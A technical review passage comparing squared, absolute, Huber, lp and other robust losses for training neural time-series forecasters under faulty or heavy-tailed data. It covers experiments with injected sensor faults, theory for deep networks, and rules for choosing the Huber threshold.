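If a forecast's losses against the clean and faulty values always add up to the same constant, and the share of faulty values, η, is below 0.5, then the expected training loss rises with the clean loss, so the same forecast minimises both. Squared loss doesn't meet this condition. Cheng and colleagues conclude that absolute loss does, but their proof needs the forecast to lie between the clean and faulty values. If the clean value is 10 and the faulty one is 20, any forecast between them has absolute errors that add up to 10, such as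 2 and 8 for a forecast of 12. A forecast of 8 has errors of 2 and 12, which add up to 14.

In a noisy series, even an ideal median forecast is below the clean value about half the time, so when faults push values upward, the condition fails for about half the targets. The theorem is exact when the window fully determines the clean value. Otherwise the forecast is biased, as in the calculation above.

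A second theorem covers Gaussian faults in the targets. These faults are symmetric around the clean value, so they don't bias the minimum of either loss. Cheng and colleagues add that performance can still fall if the training set is small or the faults are frequent.

The main experiments used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a series one step at a time. It had two layers of ten units, which is very small by current standards. It forecast one step ahead from the previous 16 readings. In one experiment with faults only in the targets, the test MAE on Traffic with missing faults at η = 0.2 was 0.302 for squared loss and 0.210 for absolute loss. With Gaussian faults, the gap was much smaller, at 0.214 for squared loss and 0.206 for absolute loss.

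The next table gives the test MAE when faults affect the whole training series, so they appear in both inputs and targets. The test data are clean, and each figure comes from the training epoch (one pass through the data) with the best test score.

| Training faults | Electricity, squared | Electricity, absolute | Traffic, squared | Traffic, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.194 |
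| Constant, η = 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.209 |
| Constant, η = 0.3 | 0.239 | 0.206 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Missing, η = 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Missing, η = 0.3 | 0.305 | 0.225 | 0.446 | 0.295 |
| Gaussian, η = 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.199 | 0.219 | 0.216 |
| Gaussian, η = 0.3 | 0.227 | 0.210 | 0.292 | 0.233 |

Absolute loss helped most when 30% of readings were missing, reducing the MAE by about a quarter on Electricity and a third on Traffic. With constant faults on Traffic, it made almost no difference to the MAE, and squared loss had the lower MSE at η = 0.3 (0.129 against 0.136). This may be because the faults were small, since a shift of 0.5 is only about 1.5 times the RMSE of the clean Traffic forecaster. With normal noise, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations at η = 0.3 moves the mean by 0.45 standard deviations and the median by 0.40.

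Gaussian faults are the other case where squared loss did well. On Electricity, it was slightly ahead at η = 0.1. At η = 0.3, absolute loss was ahead in the main results, but when Cheng and colleagues repeated the Electricity experiments three times, squared loss had the lower average error, at 0.192 against 0.210. That difference is much larger than the reported standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.004. The repeat runs also confirmed the large gap for missing readings, at 0.309 against 0.223.

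The gap also narrowed at longer horizons. When the network forecast 12 steps from 12 past readings on Electricity, the MAE with constant faults at η = 0.3 was 0.578 for squared loss and 0.575 for absolute loss. Even with 30% of readings missing, the MAEs were 0.595 and 0.572. Longer forecasts have larger residuals even without faults, so faults of the same size are less extreme by comparison.

Real sensor faults often last for many readings. To imitate this, Cheng and colleagues made the error in each faulty reading carry over to the next with probability φ. With Gaussian faults at η = 0.3, raising φ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the MAE from 0.206 to 0.479 under squared loss, but only from 0.201 to 0.206 under absolute loss. At φ = 0.9 about three quarters of all readings are faulty, but the limit of one half applies to the outcomes that follow a given window, not to all readings. After a clean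 reading, the next one is faulty only 30% of the time, and the test data contain only clean windows.

### Faulty inputs

The loss compares the forecast with the target and can't tell whether the window was correct. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept all the targets clean, trained with absolute loss, and placed the faults at the start, middle or end of the input window. These are the MAEs for missing faults at η = 0.2, including a dataset of daily exchange rates:

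| Position of the faults | Electricity | Traffic | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.182 | 0.194 | 0.047 |
| Start | 0.182 | 0.204 | 0.050 |
| Middle | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.050 |
| End | 0.223 | 0.251 | 0.214 |

Faults at the end of the window did by far the most damage, because the latest readings are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. Exchange rates are the extreme case, since tomorrow's rate is usually close to today's.

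Suppose a forecaster predicts w times the last reading, and the series changes so slowly that the right value of w is 1. If Gaussian faults with a standard deviation of 2 affect 20% of the last readings in the training windows, they raise the variance of the input from 1 to 1.8, and squared loss gives w = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. With this smaller weight, the forecasts will be too close to the average even when the input is clean.

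Absolute loss keeps w at 1 in this example only while the standard deviation of the faults is at most 4. At a standard deviation of 10, both losses give a w of about 0.05. This happens because the sensitivity term in the gradient equals the input reading for this forecaster, so a huge faulty input produces a huge step even though absolute loss has a constant slope. A network can do better than a single weight by comparing the last reading with earlier ones, but changing the loss doesn't train it to do that.

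Cheng and colleagues therefore combined absolute loss with a filter on the inputs. Their method, RobustTSF, fits a smooth trend to the training series and drops every window whose last readings are too far from the trend. On Electricity with 30% missing readings, absolute loss alone had an MAE of 0.225, the filter alone 0.237, and the two together 0.194. Across both datasets, the filter alone beat absolute loss alone in 10 of 12 settings, all except the two with 30% missing readings. However, the filter also drops windows that end in a genuine jump, so the network has fewer chances to learn what follows one.

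Faults in the inputs at forecast time also raise the error. When 5% of readings were missing from the test inputs too, the MAE on Electricity rose to 0.313 with absolute loss and 0.387 with squared loss.

Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, retested RobustTSF on disturbances that last for many steps. Their method, Co-TSFA, keeps squared loss but adds artificial disturbances to the training data. The network should ignore those that affect only the input window, but its forecast should follow those that continue into the future. An extra training term encourages the network's internal representation to change only when the future changes.

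On Traffic, with clean training data and a disturbance that continued past the end of the window, RobustTSF's MAE was 0.865 and Co-TSFA's was 0.206. On Electricity, where the training data also contained long disturbances, their MAEs were 2.785 and 0.394. RobustTSF did better on the problem it was built for, with an MAE of 0.177 on clean test data after training on Electricity with 30% Gaussian faults. Co-TSFA's MAE was 0.406 in the same test.

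This comparison is weak evidence about the losses, because the methods differ in many other ways and Co-TSFA's training included disturbances of the same shape as the long ones in the test. But it does illustrate the risk of treating every deviation as a fault. A run on cash machines looks like a fault at first, and a forecaster that ignores it will be wrong until it ends.

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models under simulated faults and found that the models with the best scores on clean data tended to be the least robust. Time series foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. Faults in individual observations left the ranking of the models largely unchanged. The catastrophic failures all came from faults in the mechanism that generates the series.

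### When the network memorises the faults

The bias calculation assumes that the network gives nearly the same forecast for similar windows, so that clean outcomes can outweigh faulty ones. A sufficiently flexible network can instead learn a separate forecast for each training window. If it reproduces every target exactly, including the faulty ones, the training loss is zero under squared, absolute, Huber, quantile and lp loss. The choice of loss then affects only how training reaches that exact fit. Under squared loss, the gradient with respect to the forecast shrinks as the forecast approaches a faulty target, whereas under absolute loss its size stays constant until the forecast reaches the target.

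When Cheng and colleagues trained on Electricity with constant faults at η = 0.3, test MAE rose between the best epoch and the last of 30, from 0.206 to 0.245 under absolute loss and from 0.239 to 0.258 under squared loss. Stopping at the right time mattered more here than the choice of loss, since absolute loss at the last epoch was worse than squared loss at its best.

Memorised faults do not account for all of this increase. With no added faults, the MAE under absolute loss still rose from 0.182 to 0.198, and with Gaussian faults at η = 0.3 it rose by only 0.009. The network was also too small to memorise a training series of about 18,000 readings, though larger networks have more capacity to do so.

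Choosing the epoch by validation loss only partly helps, because validation data from the same sensors contain the same faults. In a separate experiment with absolute loss on Electricity, Cheng and colleagues chose the epoch using a faulty validation set. With constant faults at η = 0.3, the chosen network had a test MAE of 0.252, compared with 0.222 at the best epoch. The best-epoch figures in their main results are therefore optimistic, because a practitioner has no clean test set for choosing the epoch.

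Another approach is to leave suspicious targets out of the loss. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* starts from the observation that iTransformer, a transformer-based forecaster, begins to overfit early. On ETTh1, with squared loss and a horizon of 336, its test MSE rises after the third epoch. The method applies two filters during training:

- The uncertainty filter compares the residuals for the same reading across overlapping windows. It drops the targets whose residuals vary most.
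- The anomaly filter compares the network with a simple linear forecaster. It drops the targets that the network already fits much better than the simple forecaster can, since the network may be memorising them.

Simply dropping the targets with the largest residuals would also remove patterns that the network had not yet learned. With both filters, iTransformer's average MSE fell from 0.458 to 0.415 on ETTh1 and from 0.164 to 0.157 on Electricity. Dropping the same share of targets at random gave 0.165 on Electricity, so the gain depended on which targets the filters removed.

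This is good evidence that applying squared loss to every target can hurt the forecast, but weaker evidence that the removed targets were faults. On the exchange-rate data, the anomaly filter worked best when it removed 90% of the targets, which is implausibly many to be faults. The filter probably also reduces overfitting in general. The paper's main comparison doesn't include absolute or Huber loss, so we can't tell whether either would have achieved part of the gain more simply.

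### Theory for networks with heavy-tailed noise

Extreme targets can come from a heavy tail rather than from faults. In that case the mean may still be the right forecast, and the problem is estimating it from a limited sample. *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) gave early guarantees for deep networks trained with losses of bounded slope, such as absolute and Huber loss.

Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, compared Huber loss with squared loss. They studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The noise has mean zero and a finite k-th moment (the average of |noise|ᵏ) for some k of at least 2, where a smaller k allows a heavier tail.

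The error of a Huber-trained network then has three main parts. The approximation error depends on how well any network of that size can represent the true function. The bias from using Huber loss on skewed noise is at most of the order of 1/δᵏ⁻¹ and shrinks as δ grows. The estimation error grows with δ and is about s√δ, where s is width times depth divided by √n, until it levels off at s^(1 − 1/k), its value for squared loss.

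The best δ balances the bias against the estimation error, and their sum is then of order s^(1 − 1/(2k − 1)). The table shows both formulas for s = 0.01, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Noise | Squared loss | Huber loss, best δ |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.100 | 0.046 |
| k = 4 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| k = 10 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Tails as light as normal | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Huber loss has the biggest advantage over squared loss when the tails are heaviest, and none when they are light. For a function whose smoothness (its number of derivatives) equals its effective number of inputs, with k = 2 and the best network size for each loss, halving the error takes about 32 times as many examples under squared loss and 16 times as many under Huber loss. With light-tailed noise, it takes 8 times as many.

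Huber loss has no bias if the noise is symmetric, and a fixed δ is enough to match the light-tailed rate, but δ has to grow with the sample size if the noise is skewed. Fan and colleagues also proved that the probability of a very large error falls exponentially with its size under Huber loss, while the bound for squared loss falls only as a power of the size.

In linear regression, squared loss and Huber loss converge at the same rate as long as the noise has finite variance. In deep networks, squared loss converges more slowly because the networks are flexible enough to fit individual outliers. Fan and colleagues proved this by constructing a network that fits the training data better than the true function does, yet is wrong almost everywhere.

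Suppose the true value is always 0, and so are 9,900 of 10,000 training targets. The other 100 are outliers at 10 or −10. A network with outputs limited to between −1 and 1 can put a narrow spike of height 1 toward each outlier, which lowers the squared loss there from 100 to 81, or by 1,900 across all the outliers. It could then be wrong by 0.43 on every other example and still have a lower training loss than the true function. Under Huber loss with δ = 1, each spike lowers the loss by only 1, and the network could be wrong by only 0.14 on the other examples and still have a lower loss than the true function.

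The number of spikes a network can produce grows roughly with the square of width times depth, so larger networks are more vulnerable. The construction is a worst case. It proves that some networks with nearly the lowest training loss are bad, but gradient descent may not find them.

Fan and colleagues suggest that limiting how steeply the network's output can change might let squared loss perform as well as robust losses when the tail isn't too heavy. They don't settle whether such networks can still approximate the true function well enough, and they note a lack of efficient ways to train them. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) also links the harm from heavy tails to smoothness, using a parameter that describes how noise tails and the complexity of the fitted functions interact.

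*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks with smooth units in place of ReLU, and bounds the largest error at any input instead of the average error. Huber loss guarantees that large errors are as rare under heavy-tailed noise as under light-tailed noise. Squared loss can't satisfy this guarantee, and the paper bounds only its expected error.

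Fan and colleagues assume independent examples, but overlapping training windows are dependent. Two other papers relax this assumption. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) covers data whose dependence weakens exponentially over time, and finds that Huber loss has benefits over squared loss when tails are heavy. *Robust deep learning from weakly dependent data* (2024) proves error bounds for deep networks on dependent data, even when the targets have infinite variance. In its comparison, Huber and absolute loss both outperformed squared loss, most clearly on heavy-tailed data.

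## Between squared and absolute error: the Huber threshold and the lp exponent

To set the Huber threshold δ, a developer must decide how large a residual has to be, in the units of the data, to count as large. The lp exponent p doesn't require this decision, but when p is between 1 and 2, the gradient of the loss grows without limit as the residual grows, so a large enough error in the data can shift the forecast by any amount.

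### What a lower threshold costs

Huber loss has the same minimum as squared loss when δ is larger than every residual. When δ is much smaller than almost every residual, Huber loss is close to δ|r|, which is absolute loss with its gradient scaled by δ. With δ = 0.01, the slope of Huber loss at a residual of 5 is 0.01, compared with 1 for absolute loss. Dividing Huber loss by δ makes the two slopes equal.

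A low threshold limits the damage from faults but makes poorer use of clean data. Statisticians measure this cost as efficiency, the variance of the best available estimate divided by the variance of the estimate in question. For the centre of a large sample with normal noise of standard deviation 1, the efficiency of Huber loss is

P(|Z| ≤ δ)² / E[min(|Z|, δ)²]

where Z is a standard normal variable. At δ = 1 this is 0.683²/0.516, or 90%, so Huber loss needs about 11% more data than squared loss for the same precision. The last column of the table gives the bias when 10% of targets have large upward faults. Thresholds and biases are in standard deviations of the clean noise.

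| δ | Efficiency under normal noise | Bias from 10% large upward faults |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (absolute loss) | 64% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.16 |
| 1.345 | 95% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.23 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 0.33 |
| No threshold (squared loss) | 100% | 1.00 if faults are 10, no limit as they grow |

The classical choice for the Huber threshold δ is 1.345 standard deviations, which keeps 95% efficiency. It recovers most of the efficiency lost under absolute loss, with a small increase in bias. Raising δ to 3 gains less than 5 percentage points of efficiency and nearly doubles the bias.

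Huber's 1964 paper also links δ to the expected share of faults. If the contamination is symmetric, the threshold with the lowest worst-case variance is about 1.95 standard deviations for 1% contamination, 1.40 for 5%, 1.14 for 10% and 0.86 for 20%. The classical threshold of 1.345 is optimal for just under 6% contamination.

### The same δ on different scales

These thresholds are multiples of the noise's standard deviation, but many forecasters use δ = 1, the default in common deep-learning libraries, regardless of the scale of their residuals. Freeway occupancy lies between 0 and 1, so no sensible forecast has a residual above 1, and Huber loss with δ = 1 is half the squared loss. For a factory's electricity demand, where errors are in the hundreds of kilowatts, Huber loss with the same δ is almost the same as absolute loss.

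The same δ can also have different effects within one dataset. Chen and colleagues chose δ = 1 for hourly Wikipedia page views after tuning on validation data. Their Huber-trained model had a typical error of about 2 views on the quietest pages and 140 on the busiest, so the threshold was moderate relative to errors on the quietest pages and close to zero relative to those on the busiest.

Standardising the data removes the units but solves only part of the problem. A δ of 1 then equals one standard deviation of the series, whereas the classical rule scales δ by the standard deviation of the residuals, which is smaller if the forecaster is reasonably accurate. If the RMSE on standardised data is 0.4, δ = 1 is 2.5 residual standard deviations, and only about 1% of normally distributed residuals exceed it. At a longer horizon with an RMSE of 0.8, the same δ is 1.25 residual standard deviations,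 and about 21% exceed it. A network that forecasts 720 steps at once with a fixed δ therefore trains on something close to squared loss for the near steps and on a much more robust loss for the distant ones.

Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, use δ = 1 on standardised freeway data and call it slightly conservative next to classical values of 1 to 1.345. That comparison holds only if the residuals vary about as much as the series, which would mean the forecaster had learned very little. With better forecasts, their loss is closer to squared loss than the comparison suggests. Leppich, Stenger and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Time Series Forecasting Pipeline*, choose δ separately for each dataset. Scaling each series separately brings the thresholds closer together, but it also changes how much each series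 counts in the total loss.

### Estimating the scale of the residuals

Applying the 1.345 rule requires an estimate of the residuals' standard deviation that outliers can't inflate. The usual one is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the residuals from their own median. For normal residuals, 1.483 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the rule becomes

δ = 1.345 × 1.483 × MAD ≈ 2 × MAD

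The residuals −2, −1, 0, 1 and 50 have a median of 0. Their distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 50, so the MAD is 1, which gives δ = 2. Their standard deviation is about 20, and multiplying that by 1.345 would give a threshold of 27, set almost entirely by the outlier whose influence it was meant to limit.

A network has no meaningful residuals from which to set δ before training. One solution is to train briefly with absolute loss, compute the MAD of the residuals on validation data, and then train with Huber loss at the resulting δ. Residuals on the training data are less suitable because they are too small once the network has begun to memorise its targets.

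Pesios and Stergioulas (2026), in *Inferring Neutron-Star Properties from Post-merger Gravitational-wave Spectra with Neural Networks*, avoid the extra training run by using the MAD of the target values. They set δ to 1.5 × factor × MAD and choose the factor from 1 to 6 by validation. For their multi-task network, trained on 77 simulated spectra, the chosen factor was 2. They describe the rule as a heuristic and rely on the search over factors to correct for the difference between the spread of the targets and the spread of the residuals. They warn that if δ is too small, the loss treats genuine signal as an outlier and the network may not fit the bulk of the data closely.

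δ can also be chosen on validation data without estimating scale, as long as every candidate is scored with the same metric. Scoring each candidate by Huber loss at its own δ favours the smallest threshold even if its forecasts are no better, because for fixed residuals the loss never rises as δ falls. MAE and MSE avoid this problem, but on skewed data MAE tends to favour a small δ and MSE a large one. A few faults in the validation data can also dominate the MSE.

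### Thresholds that grow with the sample

A fixed threshold δ gives a biased estimate of the mean when the noise is skewed. For this reason, *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (Feng and Wu, 2020) argues that δ should depend on the sample size and the tails of the noise. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (Sun, Zhou and Fan, 2017) criticises the 95% rule on the same grounds and lets δ grow with the number of observations n.

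The argument is simplest for an average of n observations whose noise has standard deviation σ. Capping skewed noise at δ biases the average by at most about σ²/δ. Raising δ reduces this bound but lets one extreme value move the average further, by up to about δ/n. At δ = σ√n both bounds equal σ/√n, the ordinary sampling error of an average. The bias then shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error as n grows, and no single observation can move the average by more than about that error.

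In their experiments, Sun and colleagues use

δ = c × σ̂ × √(n / log n)

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the targets and cross-validation picks c from 0.5, 1 and 1.5. For c = 1, this gives 4.7σ̂ with 100 observations, 12σ̂ with 1,000 and 33σ̂ with 10,000. If the noise has infinite variance but a finite k-th moment for some k between 1 and 2, the theory calls for a threshold that grows faster, as n to the power 1/k. The error then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and Sun and colleagues prove that no other estimator can do much better.

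The adaptive rule and the 1.345 rule can give very different forecasts. In the earlier example of five equally likely demands (10, 11, 12, 13 and 54 megawatts), the MAD is 1, so the 1.345 rule gives δ = 2 and a forecast of 12, the median. With 100 such hours, the adaptive rule gives a δ of about 79. The Huber forecast equals the mean once δ reaches 34, so the adaptive rule forecasts 20. The 1.345 rule is right if the 54 is a meter fault, and the adaptive rule is right if it is a real surge.

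Sun and colleagues say they mean robustness to heavy tails, not to Huber's contamination. With 10,000 observations and a threshold of 33 standard deviations, very large upward faults in 10% of targets would move the forecast by almost 4 standard deviations. The faults would also inflate σ̂ and therefore the threshold. For heavy-tailed inputs, Sun and colleagues also clip each input at a level that grows roughly as the fourth root of n.

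Neighbouring readings in a time series carry overlapping information, so n overstates how much data there is. Fan, Guo and Jiang (2019), in *Adaptive Huber Regression on Markov-dependent Data*, study linear models whose inputs depend on a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how slowly the chain forgets its past. The threshold and the error bound then use a discounted sample size:

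effective n = n × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

A year of hourly data has 8,760 readings. At γ = 0.9 they count as about 461 independent ones, and the threshold falls to 23% of its value for independent data. At γ = 0.99 they count as 44. Estimating γ is hard, but the guarantee still holds if the developer overestimates it. The theory also assumes that the errors are independent once the chain is known. That is doubtful for overlapping forecast windows, where a single storm affects the residuals of many neighbouring examples.

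In the deep-network theory described earlier, Fan and colleagues' guarantee that very large errors are rare holds only for thresholds below a limit that depends on the sample size and the network's complexity. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* proves a guarantee of this kind for every threshold δ, though the bias on skewed noise still depends on δ. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) covers dependent data whose inputs have a different distribution in use than in training. Its estimators use Huber or quantile loss and weight each training example by the ratio of its input's density in use to its density in training. If that ratio is bounded, they converge at nearly the best possible rate in many classical models.

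### Huber loss in a large pretrained forecaster

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Time-MoE*, report one of the clearest tests of Huber loss on a modern forecaster. Time-MoE is a time series foundation model built as a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each data point to a few of them. Shi and colleagues chose Huber loss to keep training stable on a very large and varied collection of series, then retrained the smallest version (113 million parameters) with squared loss.

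The table gives the errors at a horizon of 96 on six datasets that were not in the pretraining data. "Global Temp" contains hourly temperatures from weather stations around the world.

| Dataset | MSE, Huber | MSE, squared | MAE, Huber | MAE, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.381 | 0.383 |
| ETTh2 | 0.305 | 0.309 | 0.359 | 0.366 |
| ETTm1 | 0.338 | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.369 |
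| ETTm2 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.291 | 0.295 |
| Weather | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.221 |
| Global Temp | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.343 | 0.359 |
| Average | 0.262 | 0.267 | 0.326 | 0.332 |

Huber loss was better on every dataset and both metrics, by about 2% on average. The gain in MSE is more interesting because moving the forecasts from the mean toward the median can't explain it. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to Huber loss's robustness to outliers, which would help the network estimate its forecasts more accurately.

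The effect is small, though, and the table doesn't report variation between training runs. The gaps between the two losses are 0.003 to 0.008, and when Shi and colleagues changed only the numerical precision of training, from 16 to 32 bits, the MSE on individual datasets moved by 0.001 to 0.004. Another term in the training objective, which has a fixed weight and spreads work evenly among the experts, may also confound the comparison. Squared loss without the factor of one half is at least twice as large as Huber loss, so switching to it would make this balancing term relatively weaker. Removing the term altogether raised the average MSE to 0.275.

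*MoHETS* (2026), another mixture-of-experts forecaster, also uses Huber loss, on the grounds that an outlier's gradient goes to only a few experts and could destabilise them. The comparison of training losses in *Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives less reason to expect Huber loss to be better in general. Huber loss had the lower error in eight of twelve columns and squared loss in four, but nearly all the gaps were smaller than the reported spreads.

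### The exponent p

Neural networks have been trained with lp loss since the late 1980s, when Stephen Hanson and David Burr introduced *Minkowski-r Back-Propagation*. They replaced the squared error in the standard training algorithm with the error raised to an adjustable power r, which this report calls p. They suggested low powers to reduce the effect of outliers and noted that the largest error dominates at high powers.

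The derivative of lp loss with respect to the residual is

p |r|ᵖ⁻¹ × sign(r)

where sign(r) is 1 for a positive residual and −1 for a negative one. A residual of 10 therefore pulls 10ᵖ⁻¹ times as hard as a residual of 1. That ratio depends only on the relative size of the residuals, so changing the units of a series changes the size of the gradients but not the best forecast. An exponent of 1.5 means the same on raw and standardised data, which is not true of a threshold of 1.

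| p | Pull of a residual of 10 relative to 1 | Efficiency under normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | not comparable (non-convex) |
| 1 | 1 | 64% |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 93% |
| 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 100 | 85% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 60% |

With p between 1 and 2, lp loss penalizes large errors less heavily than squared loss does. At p = 1.5 it keeps 93% efficiency under normal noise, almost as much as Huber loss at the classical threshold, δ = 1.345. If 10% of targets have upward faults of 10 standard deviations, the forecast shifts by about 0.4 standard deviations at p = 1.5, compared with 1 under squared loss. If the faults are 1,000 standard deviations, it shifts by about 12, compared with 100 under squared loss and 0.18 under Huber loss with the same threshold. An exponent between 1 and 2 is therefore reasonable for moderately heavy tails but protects poorly against error codes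 such as −9999.

An exponent above 2 draws the forecast toward the peaks. At p = 4, a single residual of 10 contributes as large a gradient as a thousand residuals of 1, so training mostly reduces the largest errors. This may suit an operator for whom only the largest errors are costly, but the forecast is too high in ordinary hours, like the 27.9 in the five-value example. A faulty target also does more harm than under squared loss. Even with clean normal noise, p = 4 is less efficient than absolute loss.

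When p is below 1, a target's contribution to the gradient shrinks with distance and becomes very large close to the target, so the total loss has a local minimum at every observation. For the five demands at p = 0.5, a constant forecast of 12 has the lowest total loss, 9.9, against 26.1 for a forecast of 54. But gradient descent from any starting point above about 51.5 moves to 54 and stays there, because the one nearby target outweighs the four distant ones. A network's forecasts can similarly converge on a group of faulty targets, depending on where training starts.

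### Iteratively reweighted least squares

For linear forecasters there is a simple way to minimise both losses, called iteratively reweighted least squares. At the minimum of a linear model, the slopes ρ′(r) multiplied by the inputs add up to zero. Writing each slope as w × r, with w = ρ′(r)/r, turns this into the condition for a weighted least-squares fit, which has an exact solution. The weights depend on the residuals and the residuals depend on the fit, so the method alternates between them:

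1. Fit the model by ordinary least squares.
2. Compute the residuals.
3. Give each observation a weight. For Huber loss the weight is 1 if |r| is at most δ and δ/|r| otherwise. For lp loss it is (r² + ε) raised to the power (p − 2)/2, where ε is a small smoothing constant.
4. Fit the model again by weighted least squares.
5. Return to step 2 until the fit stops changing.

For a constant forecast, the weighted least-squares fit is the weighted mean. The next table shows one iteration for the five demands, starting from the ordinary mean of 20.

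| Outcome | Residual | Huber weight, δ = 4 | lp weight, p = 0.5, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 0.40 | 0.031 |
| 11 | −9 | 0.44 | 0.037 |
| 12 | −8 | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| 13 | −7 | 0.57 | 0.053 |
| 54 | 34 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| New forecast (weighted mean) | | 14.1 | 13.0 |

The next two Huber iterations give 12.55 and 12.50, and the exact minimum is 12.5. The method works because each weighted quadratic, plus a constant, touches the loss at the current residual and lies on or above it elsewhere. Lowering the sum of the quadratics therefore can't raise the loss. This holds for Huber loss and for lp loss with p up to 2. For p above 2, the quadratics no longer lie above the loss, and the iterations can overshoot.

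The smoothing constant matters most when p is small. Without it, an observation with zero residual would have infinite weight, and a fit that passed through one observation could never move away from it. In the example, a forecast that landed on 13 would stay there, even though 12 has a lower loss. With smoothing, residuals much smaller than √ε all get nearly the same weight, so the loss behaves like squared loss near zero.

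Chen and colleagues start with ε = 100 and multiply it by 0.95 after each iteration, so it halves about every 14 iterations and takes 90 to reach 1. At first, the loss treats errors of up to a few page views much as squared loss would. The fit can therefore settle near the bulk of the data before the dips around individual observations form, though this doesn't guarantee the best minimum.

A neural network has no exact weighted least-squares solution, but each step of gradient descent on Huber or lp loss applies the same weighting, because the loss's slope with respect to the residual r is w × r. Pesios and Stergioulas reweight explicitly by training once, weighting each example in proportion to 1/(|r| + ε), and training again. This is the weight for absolute loss. Two of their networks use it on top of Huber loss, so they discount badly predicted examples twice. They limit the effect by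 rescaling the weights to a fixed range, from 1 to 2 in the multi-task network.

Listing the observations with the lowest weights also helps check a model, since it shows whether the loss is discounting broken sensors or public holidays.

### Losses as assumptions about noise

Each of these losses also corresponds to a probability distribution for the residuals. If the residuals have a density proportional to exp(−ρ(r)/s), where s is a fixed scale, then minimising the total loss selects the forecasts that make the observed data most probable. Squared loss corresponds to a normal distribution, absolute loss to a Laplace distribution, and lp loss to a generalised normal distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|r/a|ᵖ) with scale a. Huber loss corresponds to a density that is normal in the centre and has exponential tails where |r| exceeds δ.

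The tails explain the different responses to extremes. Under a normal distribution, a residual of more than 5 standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million readings, or 200 years of hourly data. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, one occurs about every seven weeks. To make such a residual in the training data plausible, the forecast has to move a long way under a normal model but much less under a Laplace model.

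Chen and colleagues label squared loss "Gaussian" and the other losses "non-Gaussian" on this basis. But squared loss targets the conditional mean under any distribution with a finite variance, so it doesn't require normal noise. A good match between the loss and the noise also doesn't determine which forecast is useful. If the residuals are skewed, none of these symmetric densities fits.

The likelihood view does offer a way to learn the settings during training. For the generalised normal distribution, the quantity to minimise for each residual is

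|r/a|ᵖ + log a + log(2Γ(1 + 1/p))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The network can then adjust a and p together with its weights. The two logarithms are essential, because without them training could make the loss vanish by letting a grow without limit.

### Log-cosh, Barron's loss and bounded losses

Log-cosh loss is the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine of the residual. *Designing a Robust, Bounded, and Smooth Loss Function for Improved Supervised Learning* (Mahato and Lineesh, 2026) describes it as close to r²/2 for small residuals and to |r| − log 2 for large ones. Its slope is tanh(r), whose magnitude rises smoothly towards 1 as residuals grow, so it behaves like Huber loss with δ = 1 but with a smoother transition between the quadratic and linear regions. It has no threshold to tune, but the developer still has to choose a scale. For example,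 placing the transition around a residual of 50 requires dividing the residuals by 50 first.

Jonathan Barron's *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function* (2019) puts several losses into one formula, with a scale c and a shape α:

(|α − 2|/α) × [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1]

Barron's loss approaches squared loss as α approaches 2, and at α = 1 it is a smooth version of Huber loss. As α falls further, large residuals have less and less influence on the fit. Barron also turns the loss into a probability density, so that a network can learn α and c from the data as described above. This works only for α ≥ 0, because at negative values the loss levels off at a maximum and the corresponding density can't integrate to one.

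Mahato and Lineesh propose a bounded loss of their own, RoBoS-NN. Its slope rises to a peak at a moderate residual and then falls back almost to zero. They tested it in a small feedforward network on four series with artificial outliers. These are the MAEs on electricity load:

| Share of outliers | Squared | Absolute | Huber | Log-cosh | RoBoS-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.4 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
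| 5% | 131.2 | 145.4 | 136.2 | 133.3 | 113.3 |
| 30% | 109.5 | 164.7 | 119.7 | 104.4 | 92.3 |

The bounded loss was best at both contaminated levels and slightly worse than most of the others on clean data. This is weak evidence of robustness. Mahato and Lineesh added the outliers before splitting the data, so the test set contains them too, and the scores partly measure how well each network matches faulty values. Oddly, most errors are also lower with 30% outliers than with 5%, and on a series of gold prices the MAE of the bounded loss fell from 19.2 on clean data to 5.1 with 30% outliers. Mahato and Lineesh also tuned three settings of RoBoS-NN for each dataset and outlier level, while squared, absolute and log-cosh loss have none to tune.

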